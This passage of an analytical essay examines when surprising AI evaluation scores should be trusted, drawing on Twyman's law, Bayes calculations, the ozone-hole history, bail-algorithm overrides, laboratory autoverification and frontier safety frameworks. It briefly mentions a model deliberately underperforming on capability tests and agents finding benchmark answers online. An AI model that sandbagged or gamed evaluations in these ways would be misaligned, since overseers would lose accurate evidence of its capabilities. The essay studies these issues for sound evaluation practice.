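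The low score was still accurate for ARC Prize's chosen set-up, a plain harness that treats all developers' models alike, but it was a poor guide to how Sol performs in OpenAI's own products. OpenAI had an obvious motive to investigate a score that made its model seem weak. A developer has less reason to question a score that is too good. If an upper limit is set in advance, others can at least see when a developer has not questioned a score above it.

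### Twyman's law and when it holds

People who run online experiments have a rule of thumb for striking results, known as Twyman's law after the market researcher Tony Twyman: "Any figure that looks interesting or different is usually wrong". Kohavi's *Seven rules of thumb for web site experimenters* illustrates it with Microsoft's Bing search engine. Across thousands of experiments there, the effects of site changes on sessions per user were centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 0.25%. An apparent gain of 2% would be eight standard deviations from zero, so a counting error is a much more likely explanation than a real gain.

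Kohavi's argument rests on Bayes' rule, which combines how common something is with how strongly the evidence points to it. If one idea in 500 works, and an experiment detects 80% of real improvements and wrongly passes 5% of useless changes, then an idea that passes has a 3.1% chance of being a real improvement. Most of the positives are false, as with the scanner that searched for rare cheating.

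The same reasoning applies to measurement faults in AI evaluations. Take 1,000 runs and assume that 10% have a fault. Assume also that a surprising score appears in 30% of the faulty runs and in 2% of the sound ones:

| | Faulty | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprising score | 30 | 18 | 48 |
| Normal-looking score | 70 | 882 | 952 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Of the 48 surprising scores, 30 (62.5%) come from faulty runs, so Twyman's law holds here, though not by much. An evaluator who rejected every surprising score would throw away 18 sound results. A normal-looking score has a 7.4% chance of being faulty, only a little better than the 10% chance before anyone saw a score. Since 70 of the 100 faulty runs look normal, only a check on a sample of normal-looking scores would find them.

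These inputs are invented, and the result depends heavily on them:

| Case | Runs with a fault | Surprising, if faulty | Surprising, if sound | Chance that a surprising score is faulty | Chance that a normal-looking score is faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 10% | 30% | 2% | 62.5% | 7.4% |
| Faults are common | 30% | 30% | 2% | 86.5% | 23.4% |
| Faults are rare | 2% | 30% | 2% | 23.4% | 1.4% |
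| Sound runs often surprise | 10% | 30% | 10% | 25.0% | 8.0% |
| Faults seldom affect the score much | 10% | 5% | 2% | 21.7% | 9.7% |

In the last three cases most surprising scores are correct, so the law fails. With the other inputs as in the original example, it fails when fewer than 6.25% of runs are faulty, or when more than 3.3% of sound runs give a surprising score. At Bing both conditions favoured the law, because real effects on sessions per user were tiny and thousands of earlier experiments had established their range. An evaluator testing a new kind of model has far less earlier evidence and will see more surprising scores that are correct.

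How far a score falls outside the range also matters. A score just outside it may be due to chance, but one far outside it needs a fault or a real change to explain it. Finding out which can take a long time. Kohavi (2012) reports that several puzzling experiments at Microsoft each took weeks to months of analysis.

### When the surprise is real

Scientists doubted surprising readings that were real before the Antarctic ozone hole was discovered, but the popular version of what happened is wrong. In that version, told in Lawrence Hall of Science's *The Loss of ’84 and the Surprise of ’85*, NASA researchers had instructed their computer to ignore satellite readings outside the expected range, and they found the low values only after a British team reported the hole from ground measurements in May 1985.

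NASA's software flagged ozone readings below 180 Dobson units, equivalent to a layer of pure ozone 1.8 millimetres thick, because nobody had reliably measured so little ozone before 1983, but it kept the flagged readings. *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (Bhartia and McPeters, 2018) gives a first-hand account. The data for October 1983 reached the front of the processing queue in mid-1984, and the team noticed the problem within hours. It first suspected the satellite, which was well past its design life, but soon ruled that out.

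The team then looked for a second measurement. The only ground data available came from a station at the South Pole, which had reported about 300 units where the satellite showed fewer than 180. The station's readings were wrong because its observers had used the wrong wavelengths, as McPeters explains in a letter printed in *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (Pukelsheim, 1990). In October 1984 the station sent new data, which agreed with the satellite, and in December the NASA team submitted a summary of its findings to a conference.

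In *Discovering the ozone hole*, Kleespies (2015) recalls working at NASA in 1978, when he plotted where software had failed to process satellite readings from 1970 and 1971. Failures involving ozone below about 200 units occurred mainly over Antarctica. The senior scientists discussed his plot for most of an hour without resolving the matter. Kleespies believes the plot showed an early sign of ozone loss, but this is uncertain. Bhartia and McPeters note that nobody could tell at the time whether such values were errors.

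Most of this evidence comes from NASA staff, who had a reputation to defend. Joseph Farman, who led the British team, said in an oral-history interview that NASA had flagged about 70% of the October data and that nobody was looking at the flags. A reader quotes him in a comment on *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?* (Gavin, 2017). The article supports NASA's account and blames poor communication between research groups. The conference summary is the best evidence on this point, because the NASA team submitted it five months before Farman's paper appeared.

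NASA's doubts were reasonable. The satellite took about 50 million readings a year, and some were bound to be bad, especially when the sun was low in the sky, as it is over Antarctica in early spring. The processing method also relied on 21 standard ozone profiles with totals between 200 and 650 units, so it was least reliable for the values that had become important. The team was delayed because it trusted a second measure that nobody had checked. When two measures disagree, either may be wrong, including the one with the longer record.

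### One model, two scores

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, received two ARC-AGI-3 scores from ARC Prize on the same day: 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. With the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward. With the Provider Adapter, it also keeps its private reasoning between moves, and the software summarises long conversations. The same two changes had nearly tripled Sol's score on the public games in July, so anyone who had read OpenAI's report could have predicted a large gap.

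With the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort, Astra scored 96.7%, 34 points more than with the Standard harness at maximum effort. Much of the apparent difference in ability therefore comes from the harness. A range of scores from one harness is little help in judging whether a score from the other is surprising.

Many reports nevertheless compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. TNW acknowledges in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage did too. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the correct comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on that harness. The mistake inflated a gain of 55 percentage points to 92.

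The evidence suggests that the remaining 55 points reflect real progress. ARC Prize calls Astra a noticeable step change. Before launching the benchmark, it had expected AI systems to need more moves than people even in games they could solve, but with the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of levels. Other tests showed less improvement. TNW reports that Astra initially scored 61 on Artificial Analysis's general index, the same as its predecessor. The two results can both be right, because the index covers a wider range of work than puzzle games.

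Rapid progress of this kind makes old expectations unreliable. AS 2305 notes that relationships are more predictable in a stable environment, and frontier AI is far from stable. An evaluator who based the expected range on Sol's 7.8% would have found 62.7% almost impossible to believe, but would have been less surprised if they had also considered Claude Opus 5's score of 30.2%. In the Bayes example, if outdated ranges raise the share of sound runs that look surprising from 2% to 10%, the chance that a surprising score is faulty drops from 62.5% to 25%.

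It is better to rebuild the range for each new model from the latest results on the same harness than to widen it, because more faulty scores will fall inside a wider range. ARC Prize now publishes results for both harnesses and labels each one, so evaluators can rebuild the range this way for ARC-AGI-3.

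## When a score can be accepted without review

An expert who examines the material behind a score can reach a worse decision than someone who just accepts the score. In the Bayes example, 18 of the 48 surprising scores were sound, and a reviewer who distrusts unexpected results may reject those along with the faulty ones. Psychologists have compared expert judgement with simple formulas since at least the 1940s, and the results strongly support accepting scores as they are.

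### Formulas and experts

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts' predictions, such as whether a patient would recover, with predictions from a formula based on earlier cases. The formula did at least as well as the expert in every study.

Grove and colleagues pooled 136 such studies in a meta-analysis in 2000. Formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. They were clearly better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and experts were clearly better in 6% to 16%. In the rest, formulas and experts were about equally accurate, which still favours the formula because it is cheaper. Meehl put the share of studies in which experts did better lower, at no more than 5%, in a later preface to his book, which Pollock quotes in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*.

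Experts who could see a formula's answer were still less accurate than the formula. In a 1989 article in *Science*, Dawes, Faust and Meehl describe an experiment in which 29 judges used a personality test to decide whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. A formula that added three of the test's scales and subtracted two others was right 70% of the time. The judges averaged 62%, and the best reached 67%. When the judges were given the formula's result to use as they liked, they improved a little, but every one would have done better by always following it.

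One explanation is that a formula always gives the same answer for the same facts, while an expert's answer can change with tiredness or the last case they saw. People are good at collecting information but less good at combining it. An organisation can therefore ask its experts to decide whether an answer meets each criterion in a rubric, then use software to add up the results.

Meehl allowed for one exception, now known as the broken-leg case. Suppose a formula correctly gives a man a 90% chance of going to the cinema this week, because he goes nearly every week. Someone who knows that he broke his leg this morning should ignore the formula, because the injury is decisive, easy to check and not included in the formula. But Dawes, Faust and Meehl found that experts who were free to make exceptions made too many, and more of their corrections were wrong than right.

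In AI evaluation, a missing software package or a leaked answer is a "broken leg", a specific fact that justifies overriding the score. The benchmark audits found that such facts are common, and a reviewer usually has to read the transcript or the test to discover them. The research therefore gives little reason to stop reading transcripts, but good reason not to let reviewers change scores on a general impression. To change a score, a reviewer should have to name a specific fault that a colleague can confirm.

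### When people override algorithms

The best recent evidence on overrides comes from bail hearings. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city. An algorithm predicts whether each defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again before trial, and recommends release or detention, but the judge makes the final decision.

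Judges may override the algorithm because they want to release more or fewer people, or because they disagree about who is risky. To isolate the disagreement about risk, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For example, they compared a judge who releases 80% of defendants with an algorithm that releases the 80% with the lowest risk scores. Nobody can observe how detained defendants would have behaved if released. But the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so the researchers could estimate this from the behavior of defendants released by more lenient judges.

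Overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than they would have by choosing at random.

The other 10% beat the algorithm. They had about as much experience as their colleagues and overrode it about as often, for similar defendants. They seem to have made better use of facts that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the less accurate judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less accurate judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

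Other studies have mixed results. Angelova and colleagues cite research in which hiring managers who often overrode recommendations made worse hires. They also cite a study in which doctors and their close relatives followed medication guidelines less often than other people, perhaps because they knew more. In child welfare, caseworkers' overrides have sometimes improved accuracy. A randomised trial of another bail algorithm found that replacing the judge with the algorithm would have made decisions less accurate.

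Pressing people to follow an algorithm does not necessarily improve outcomes. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024) found that just before an election, judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. The rate of missed court dates and new arrests hardly changed.

People may also refuse to use an algorithm at all, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. In experiments by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes were less willing to rely on it, even when they had also seen it outperform a human forecaster. A company that has just found one bad benchmark score may react the same way and send every score to review, even if its reviewers make more mistakes than the software.

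### Automating the confident cases

The studies above mostly compare a person with an algorithm. An organisation can also divide the cases between them, and Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky tested how best to do so in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised August 2026). In their experiment, members of the public checked facts with help from an AI model.

The researchers used about 42,000 statements based on Wikipedia, 65% of them true. OpenAI's GPT-4o, without internet access, estimated the probability that each statement was true. The researchers then calibrated these probabilities, adjusting them so that, for example, about 80% of the statements given a probability of 80% were true.

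In the first stage, in July 2024, 1,501 people in the United States judged 30 statements each. They saw the AI's probability and a link to a Google search, and earned 35 cents for each correct answer, with a chance of a further $20 that rose with their accuracy. They were right 73.5% of the time. Simply following the AI would have given 73.3%, but these similar averages hide large differences between cases:

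| AI's probability that the statement is true | Accuracy of following the AI | Estimated accuracy of people who saw the probability |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% |
| 57% | 57% | 64% |
| 81% | 81% | 79% |

People did better than the AI when it was unsure and worse when it was confident. If *x* is the AI's probability that a statement is true, the AI's answer is correct with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. The best policy is to let the AI decide when this probability is higher than people's accuracy on statements with the same *x*. In this experiment, that meant letting the AI decide when *x* was below 33% or above 69%, and giving people the rest.

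In September 2024 the researchers tested this policy and four others on a new group, whose members judged eight statements under each. Accuracy for "AI alone" in the table below is a calculation:

| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 68.9% |
| People, who see the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| People, who see only whether it is low, middling or high | 72.5% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people who do not see its probability for the case | 74.7% |
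| AI when confident, otherwise people who see its probability | 74.9% |

All five tested results were within 1.6 percentage points of the first-stage predictions. Dividing the cases worked best, but showing people the AI's probability for the uncertain cases added almost nothing. An organisation can therefore hide a doubtful score from its expert reviewers without losing much accuracy.

People under-used the AI's assessment mainly because they trusted their own information too much. They were wrong about 29% of the statements they called definitely false and 16% of those they called definitely true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting people's distrust of the AI would have added only 0.1. People also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it was most unsure, but this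 had only a modest effect. Earlier research found that radiologists, by contrast, judged their own ability fairly well but gave too little weight to the AI. The remedy may therefore differ between professionals and the public.

The researchers then estimated what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, and web search. On its own, Sol correctly classified 86.4% of a sample of 5,000 statements. The best division of cases between Sol and people still gave people 13.9% of them, but raised accuracy only to 86.7%. If people saw Sol's assessment and decided every case themselves, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. On these figures, requiring a person to approve every result would do more harm than good.

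This estimate is less certain than the experiment because nobody tested people with Sol. It depends on people responding to a given probability as they did in 2024, whichever model it came from. The participants were also members of the public who spent an average of 47 seconds on each statement. An expert who spends a day on a transcript may find much more.

Agarwal and colleagues examined 20 of Sol's apparent errors and traced 12 to a wrong or ambiguous answer in the answer key. If the same proportion held for all its apparent errors, Sol would have been wrong on about 5% of the statements rather than 13.6%. Twenty cases are too few to be sure, but they strengthen the case for automation. They also show why someone should read the cases behind a score, since the researchers would otherwise have blamed the model for mistakes in the key.

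### Whether one score meets the assumptions

The policy in the fact-checking experiment depends on three things. There must be many similar cases, so that the evaluator can learn how often people and software are right. The software must give calibrated probabilities. And someone must know the correct outcomes, at least for a sample. Individual marks and alerts can meet these requirements, but a benchmark total or an audit rating seldom does:

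| Automated score | Many similar cases | Calibrated probability | Known outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge's mark on one answer | Yes, often hundreds in a run | Possible, after comparison with experts' marks | Experts can mark a sample |
| Monitor's alert | Yes | Possible, if staff record which alerts were correct | Only for cases that someone investigates |
| Benchmark total | Few | No | Rarely |
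| Audit rating | Few | No | Usually only if a failure comes to light |

A benchmark total of 81% means that the grader passed 81% of the attempts, not that the total has an 81% chance of being right. An audit that ends in "pass" also gives no probability that the result is right. A confidence interval doesn't provide that probability either, because it leaves out faults that affect every run.

Meehl's book quotes the psychologist Gordon Allport's objection that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, a particular delinquent from a broken home does not necessarily have an 80% chance of reoffending. This objection is weak over many decisions, because someone who ignores the 80% rate will make more mistakes than someone who uses it. It is stronger for a benchmark total, because the evaluator may have no group of similar totals with known errors from which to calculate an error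 rate.

Outcomes can also be missing for one side of a decision. A company that buys a model finds out whether it works, but if it rejects the model because of a low score, it may never learn that the score was wrong. The bail researchers had the same problem with detained defendants, but they could estimate the missing outcomes because the court had assigned cases almost at random. Companies can rarely use this method because few of them choose software almost at random.

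An evaluator can still use the fact-checking policy inside a benchmark. Suppose an LLM judge marks 2,000 answers and gives each mark a calibrated probability of being correct. The evaluator can accept the marks with high probabilities and send the rest to experts. This makes the total more reliable, but only by reducing marking errors. If the agent found the answers online, every mark may be correct and have a high probability, and the total will still overstate the agent's ability.

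### Conditions for accepting a surprising score

The expected loss from accepting a score depends on how likely the score is to be wrong, how much damage a wrong score would do, and how likely it is that nothing would stop the damage in time. A review is not worth doing if it would cost more than this loss. An evaluator can therefore accept even a surprising score when there is good evidence that one of these factors is very small, or that all three together are small enough.

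A measured error rate is the most direct evidence, but it has to come from similar cases, which for a surprising score means earlier surprising scores. In the Bayes example, 10% of all runs had a fault, but 62.5% of the runs with surprising scores did, so relying on the 10% would badly underestimate the risk. Suppose an evaluator has investigated 50 surprising scores from the same benchmark and scaffold and found two faulty ones. The estimated error rate is 4%, although with so few cases the true rate could be as high as 14%. The rate also goes out of date, because wrong answer keys matter more as models improve.

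The evaluator can tolerate a higher error rate when a mistake would do little harm or be easy to undo. A team that picks one of two coding agents for a week's trial loses little if the score was wrong, but a developer that publishes a model's weights (the numbers needed to run it) cannot take them back. Many decisions fall between these two, and calling them reversible can be misleading. A company can switch off a faulty customer-service agent at any time, but it will only do so if someone notices the fault. A decision is reversible in practice when someone is responsible for checking the results and has the authority to stop.

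When a second measure agrees with the first, the score can be much less likely to be faulty, provided the two measures do not share the same fault. In the earlier example, 30 of the 48 surprising scores were faulty and 18 were sound. Suppose a second benchmark agrees with 90% of the sound scores but, because it has different tasks and a different grader, with only 10% of the faulty ones. It will agree with about 16 sound scores and 3 faulty ones, so a score it agrees with has a 16% chance of being faulty instead of 62.5%. If the second benchmark has the same leaked answers as the first and agrees with 90% of both groups, the chance stays at 62.5%. Before relying on agreement, the evaluator should list the likely faults and check whether each would affect both measures.

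Software can check some answers so thoroughly that a reviewer would add little. The clearest example is a formal proof, a mathematical argument written in a language that a computer can check. A program called a proof checker verifies that every step follows from the ones before, so it does not matter how the AI system found the proof or whether its score is surprising. The software must also reject proofs that rely on added assumptions, because some proof languages let the writer leave a gap to fill in later.

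The proof may still be of the wrong statement. Mathematicians believe, but have not proved, that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. Suppose someone translates this as "for every number N there is a number p larger than N such that p is prime or p + 2 is prime". The "or" should be "and", and the mistake makes the statement follow easily from the fact that there are infinitely many primes. The checker will correctly accept a short proof, and the system will get credit for solving a famous problem. An expert should therefore compare the formal statement with the original question. This takes much less time than reading a long proof, and evaluators who reuse the statements need to do it only once.

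Ordinary unit tests are also mechanical, but they offer much weaker assurance, as the SWE-bench audits showed. A test runs a program only on selected inputs, while a proof can cover every input its statement allows.

Finally, an evaluator may accept a doubtful score if a later check will catch any error before it does harm. A company that chooses a coding agent because of an inflated score is partly protected if its engineers read every change the agent makes before using it. The later check must look for the relevant fault and use evidence other than the score. A release committee that sees only the benchmark total cannot correct it. Reviewers who have the right evidence will still miss the error if they defer to the score.

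If none of these conditions holds, the decision needs expert review. If no available reviewer is likely to do better than the software, withholding the score makes more sense than asking a reviewer to approve it.

### Two similar-looking cases

A hypothetical company maintains 200 small encryption routines. Its engineers have already written and checked a formal specification of exactly what each routine must do. The company asks an AI agent to prove that the routines meet their specifications. The company expects between 90 and 120 proofs and gets 171.

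The company can accept this result without having an expert read the proofs. The agent could not alter the specifications, the checker rejects added assumptions, and the other 29 routines still go through the company's existing test process. A specification might leave something out, such as whether the time a routine takes reveals part of a secret key, but the company tests for this separately before every release. Even if the agent copied some proofs from a public source, they are still valid, and valid proofs are what the company needs. However, it should not conclude that the agent could prove 85% of a new set of routines, because copied proofs are weak evidence of ability.

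A company choosing a coding agent in July 2026 might have argued similarly for accepting the best score on SWE-bench Pro without review. The score was surprising because it had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. But OpenAI had recommended the benchmark, software had marked every answer by running tests, and the best score on SWE-bench Verified was almost the same. The company's engineers would also read the agent's code before using it.

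The company could reasonably have used the score to choose an agent for a one-month trial on its own software faults, with the right to cancel, but this evidence would not have justified a large purchase. Passing the tests did not prove that the code was correct, and OpenAI's reviewers judged that so many tests were too strict, or came with such incomplete instructions, that a model could hardly score above 75% honestly. Both benchmarks use public code, so models could have seen the answers to both, which made the benchmarks' agreement weak evidence. The engineers might have kept bad code out of the product, but they would have spent hours rejecting it, and the company would still have had to pay for the agent.

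## Setting the threshold for expert review

The same SWE-bench Pro score could justify a one-month trial but not a large purchase, because the purchase put much more at stake. Organisations that receive many scores have to compare stakes like these repeatedly, and a simple rule makes the comparison consistent.

### When a review is worth its cost

Let *p* be the probability that a score has a fault, estimated as in the Bayes example, and *L* the loss from acting on a faulty score. *L* counts only the harm that the organisation would have avoided by knowing about the fault. If the organisation would have made the same decision anyway, *L* is zero and a review is pointless. The expected loss from accepting the score without review is *p* × *L*.

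A review costs *C*, which includes the delay as well as the expert's time. If the score is faulty, the expert finds the fault with probability *d*, so the organisation still acts on a faulty score with probability *p* × (1 − *d*). If the score is sound, the expert may wrongly overturn it, with probability *f* and at a cost of *M*. With a review, the expected loss is therefore:

*C* + *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *M*

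The review is worth doing if this is less than *p* × *L*. Subtracting *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L* from both sides gives the rule, which is to review when:

*p* × *d* × *L* > *C* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *M*

The left side is the loss that a review prevents on average. The right side includes the cost of the review and the average damage from sound scores that the expert overturns.

Take an expert who charges $1,500 a day, needs four days for a review and finds 80% of faults. *C* is then $6,000 and *d* is 0.8. In the Bayes example, the chance of a fault was 62.5% for a surprising score and 7.4% (exactly 0.07/0.952) for a normal-looking one. If the expert never overturns a sound score, reviewing a surprising score pays when 0.625 × 0.8 × *L* is more than $6,000, which means a loss above $12,000. For a normal-looking score, the loss has to be above $102,000. The last column below assumes instead that the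 expert wrongly overturns 5% of sound scores, and that each of these mistakes costs as much as acting on a faulty score (*M* = *L*):

| Score | Chance of a fault | Review pays above (*f* = 0) | Review pays above (*f* = 0.05, *M* = *L*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprising | 62.5% | $12,000 | about $12,500 |
| Normal-looking | 7.4% | $102,000 | $480,000 |

Experts' mistakes matter far more for normal-looking scores because so many of those scores are sound. Suppose experts reviewed all 1,000 scores in the example. Among the 48 surprising scores, they would correct 24 of the 30 faulty ones and wrongly overturn about one of the 18 sound ones. Among the 952 normal-looking scores, they would correct 56 of the 70 faulty ones but wrongly overturn 44 of the 882 sound ones. The organisation would spend $5.7 million on those 952 reviews for a net gain of 12 correct scores, or about $480,000 each. If the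 experts overturned more than 6.3% of sound scores, reviewing normal-looking scores would add more errors than it removed, and so do harm however high the stakes.

*M* is often smaller than *L*. A company that wrongly rejects the best coding agent and buys the second best may lose little. If *M* is a tenth of *L*, reviewing a normal-looking score is worth the cost when *L* is above about $111,000, which is close to the threshold for an expert who makes no such mistakes. *M* can also be larger than *L*, for example when a hospital switches off a reliable warning system because of a mistaken review.

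An organisation can also work out, for each kind of decision, how likely a fault has to be before a review pays. Solving the rule for *p* gives *p* > (*C* + *f* × *M*) / (*d* × *L* + *f* × *M*). With the same costs as before:

| Loss from a faulty score | Lowest *p* worth reviewing (*f* = 0) | Lowest *p* worth reviewing (*f* = 0.05, *M* = *L*) |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 75% | 76% |
| $50,000 | 15% | 20% |
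| $500,000 | 1.5% | 7.3% |
| $5 million | 0.15% | 6.0% |

When experts make mistakes, a larger potential loss lowers the threshold only up to a point. In the last column, the threshold never falls below 5.9%, however large the loss. An organisation that wants to catch rarer faults would gain more from better reviewers than from more reviews, and it can only find out how good its reviewers are by testing them.

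### Thresholds in clinical laboratories

Clinical laboratories routinely apply thresholds of this kind to blood tests. In a practice called autoverification, software releases each result to the doctor unless the result breaks a rule, in which case a specialist checks it first. Laboratories often base these rules on guidance from the Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute (CLSI), which writes standards for medical testing.

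*Combined strategy of knowledge‐based rule selection and historical data percentile‐based range determination* describes the system that Zhongshan Hospital set up in 2012 with the help of this guidance. The system had 359 rules covering 60 tests. Of these, 227 concerned the instrument, with 120 for the range it can measure and 107 for its alarms. Another 60 set limits on the results themselves, and 60 were delta checks, which compare a result with the same patient's previous one. Eight rules flagged critical values, and four flagged results that were inconsistent with each other, such as a part larger than the total. The software released a report only if it broke none of the rules.

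A delta check can use the difference between two results, the percentage change, or either of these divided by the time between the tests. The choice can greatly affect how many results are held back. *Establishment and application of autoverification system for HbA1c testing* compares two options for HbA1c, a test that reflects a patient's average blood sugar over the past two to three months. The laboratory calculated that measurement error and normal variation alone could change a result by up to 8.5% of its previous value, at the 99% confidence level, so it sent larger changes to a specialist. Under this limit, the software would hold back a rise from 6.0 to 6.6 (10%) but pass a rise from 10.0 to 10.6 (6%). The laboratory also tried a fixed limit of 0.5 points, which would hold back both. The fixed limit held back 4.6% of results, nearly four times as many as the percentage limit.

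An AI evaluator can calculate a similar limit for two versions of a model. If each version scores about 63% on 200 tasks, each score has a standard deviation of 3.4 points from chance alone. If the scores are independent, the difference between them has a standard deviation of 4.8 points (√2 × 3.4), and 99% of chance differences are within about 12 points (2.58 × 4.8). The limit should be narrower if the versions tend to fail the same tasks.

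Laboratories typically let software release about three-quarters to four-fifths of samples. *Designing and Evaluating an Autoverification RCV-Based System for Thyroid Function Profiles* drew on 1.39 million results from six years, and reports that the median time to produce a result fell from 122 minutes to 89. *Design and evaluation of a LIS-based autoverification system for coagulation assays* followed 83,699 samples for blood-clotting tests over six months in 2017. Together with the blood-sugar study, they give these release rates:

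| Test | Released automatically |
|---|---|
| Thyroid function | 75.2% at first, 77.8% after adjustments |
| Blood sugar (HbA1c) | 78.8% to 83.7%, depending on the set of rules |
| Blood clotting, whole samples | 78.9% |
| Blood clotting, single tests | 91% to 96% |

Whole samples pass less often than individual tests because any one test on a sample can break a rule. In July 2017, the software released 92% to 94% of results for each of the four clotting tests, but only 78% of whole samples. AI developers will see the same effect if they run several scanners on every transcript. If ten scanners each wrongly flag 3% of clean transcripts and their errors are independent, together they will flag about 26% of clean transcripts.

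A release rate measures how much work the software saves, not whether the released results were right. A laboratory could raise the rate to 100% by deleting its rules. Laboratories therefore test the rules before relying on them. The Croatian guidance *National recommendations of the Working Group for Post-analytics of the Croatian Society* recommends that they first write down what counts as success, including the share of results the software should release, and then test every rule without letting the software release any patient's results during the test.

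*The effect of auto-verification on turnaround time* describes a laboratory that discovered through such a test that its limits were too wide. It had set the limits for electrolytes (salts such as sodium and potassium) to the normal range plus the measurement error it was willing to allow. Minor disturbances, such as unstable voltage or changes in the conductivity of the water, then shifted some results by too little for the delta checks to catch, and the software kept approving them. The laboratory noticed only because staff were checking the same results by hand, and it narrowed the limits to the normal range.

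Limits that suit one laboratory may also be wrong for another. In the thyroid study, 96.7% of samples came from adults, so the researchers wrote no separate rules for children, who naturally have higher levels of one of the hormones. A children's hospital that copied those limits would hold back many results from healthy children. A monitor's threshold can fail the same way when a company applies it to a different group of customers.

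### Evaluation triggers at AI developers

A laboratory can tune its limits on more than a million past results. A developer testing a new model has far fewer comparable scores, so it relies more on judgement to set its thresholds.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Before releasing a covered model, OpenAI runs automated tests called scalable evaluations. Each has an indicative threshold, a score chosen in advance as a sign that the model may have reached a dangerous level. OpenAI can follow these tests with more thorough studies called deep dives, which may include experts' attempts to get dangerous help from the model, laboratory experiments and tests by outside organisations.

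OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company, reviews the results and decides what to do next. When a score is above the threshold, the group can conclude that the model has reached the dangerous level, conclude that it has not, or ask for a deep dive. If the scores stay below their thresholds, the group may recommend no further action. A laboratory's software, by contrast, holds back every result that breaks a rule. OpenAI's discretion lets the group investigate a low score that seems suspicious, but it also lets the group skip an investigation that would delay a release, and outsiders can't tell in advance which scores will be investigated.

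The framework does account for scores that are too low. OpenAI treats any single measurement as a lower bound on a model's capability, because other people may find ways to get more out of the model. If a model underperforms on purpose, OpenAI plans to change how it tests the model or to use a cautious upper estimate. A surprisingly high score can also trigger more testing, because small updates to a model need the full set of tests if they bring "unexpectedly significant increases in capability".

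OpenAI's handling of Astra is an example of this arrangement. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, based on internal evaluations and expert assessments, it could not rule out a Critical level of cyber capability. Critical is the higher of the framework's two levels and requires safeguards during development as well as before release. OpenAI then gathered more evidence, ran further evaluations, and confirmed the Critical level in *Path to Astra* on 1 September.

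OpenAI acted before it had confirmation. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) reports that the company had begun monitoring every use of Astra with tools and that many Astra workloads remained paused until they met stricter security requirements. Acting first was sensible because OpenAI would have lost a few weeks of work if later evaluations had cleared the model, while waiting could have let a dangerous system run without adequate protection.

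Google DeepMind (2025) describes early-warning evaluations as the core of its risk assessment, which also includes a wider analysis of the model and an explicit decision on whether the risk is acceptable. The alert threshold should be low enough to leave time for a response. Suppose test scores rise by 5 points a month, the developer tests every two months, and safeguards take three months to build. The score may rise by 10 points before the next test and by another 15 while the developer builds the safeguards, so the threshold must be at least 25 points below the dangerous level.

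Google updated its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) to version 3.1 in April 2026, adding a new kind of threshold, Tracked Capability Levels, in some areas. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, describes this as an improvement but criticises the framework for still relying on internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

Anthropic puts more weight on reports that outsiders can review. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026; version 3.4, in effect from 8 July) requires the company to produce Risk Reports on the dangers of its models and sets rules for choosing external reviewers and giving them access. According to Anthropic's change log, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps to choose the company's directors, has been able to request an external review since April and must approve the reviewers. Someone outside management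 can therefore ask for a review even when every score looks normal. But the reviewers start from what the company has written, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, points out that the reports still rely largely on self-reporting.

### Reviewer capacity and alert fatigue

The cost rule treats each review separately, but experts have limited time. When they cannot do every worthwhile review, an organisation should start with the ones that bring the largest net benefit per day of expert work.

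Which score to review first can depend on how often the experts make mistakes. Suppose a surprising score affects a decision with $20,000 at stake, and a normal-looking score affects one with $400,000 at stake. Each review takes four days and costs $6,000. If the experts never overturn a sound score, reviewing the surprising score prevents an average loss of $10,000 and reviewing the normal-looking one prevents about $23,500, so the normal-looking score should come first. If they wrongly overturn 5% of sound scores, and *M* equals *L*, the averages drop to about $9,600 for the surprising score and $5,000 for the normal-looking one. The surprising score should then come first, and reviewing the normal-looking one no longer covers its cost.

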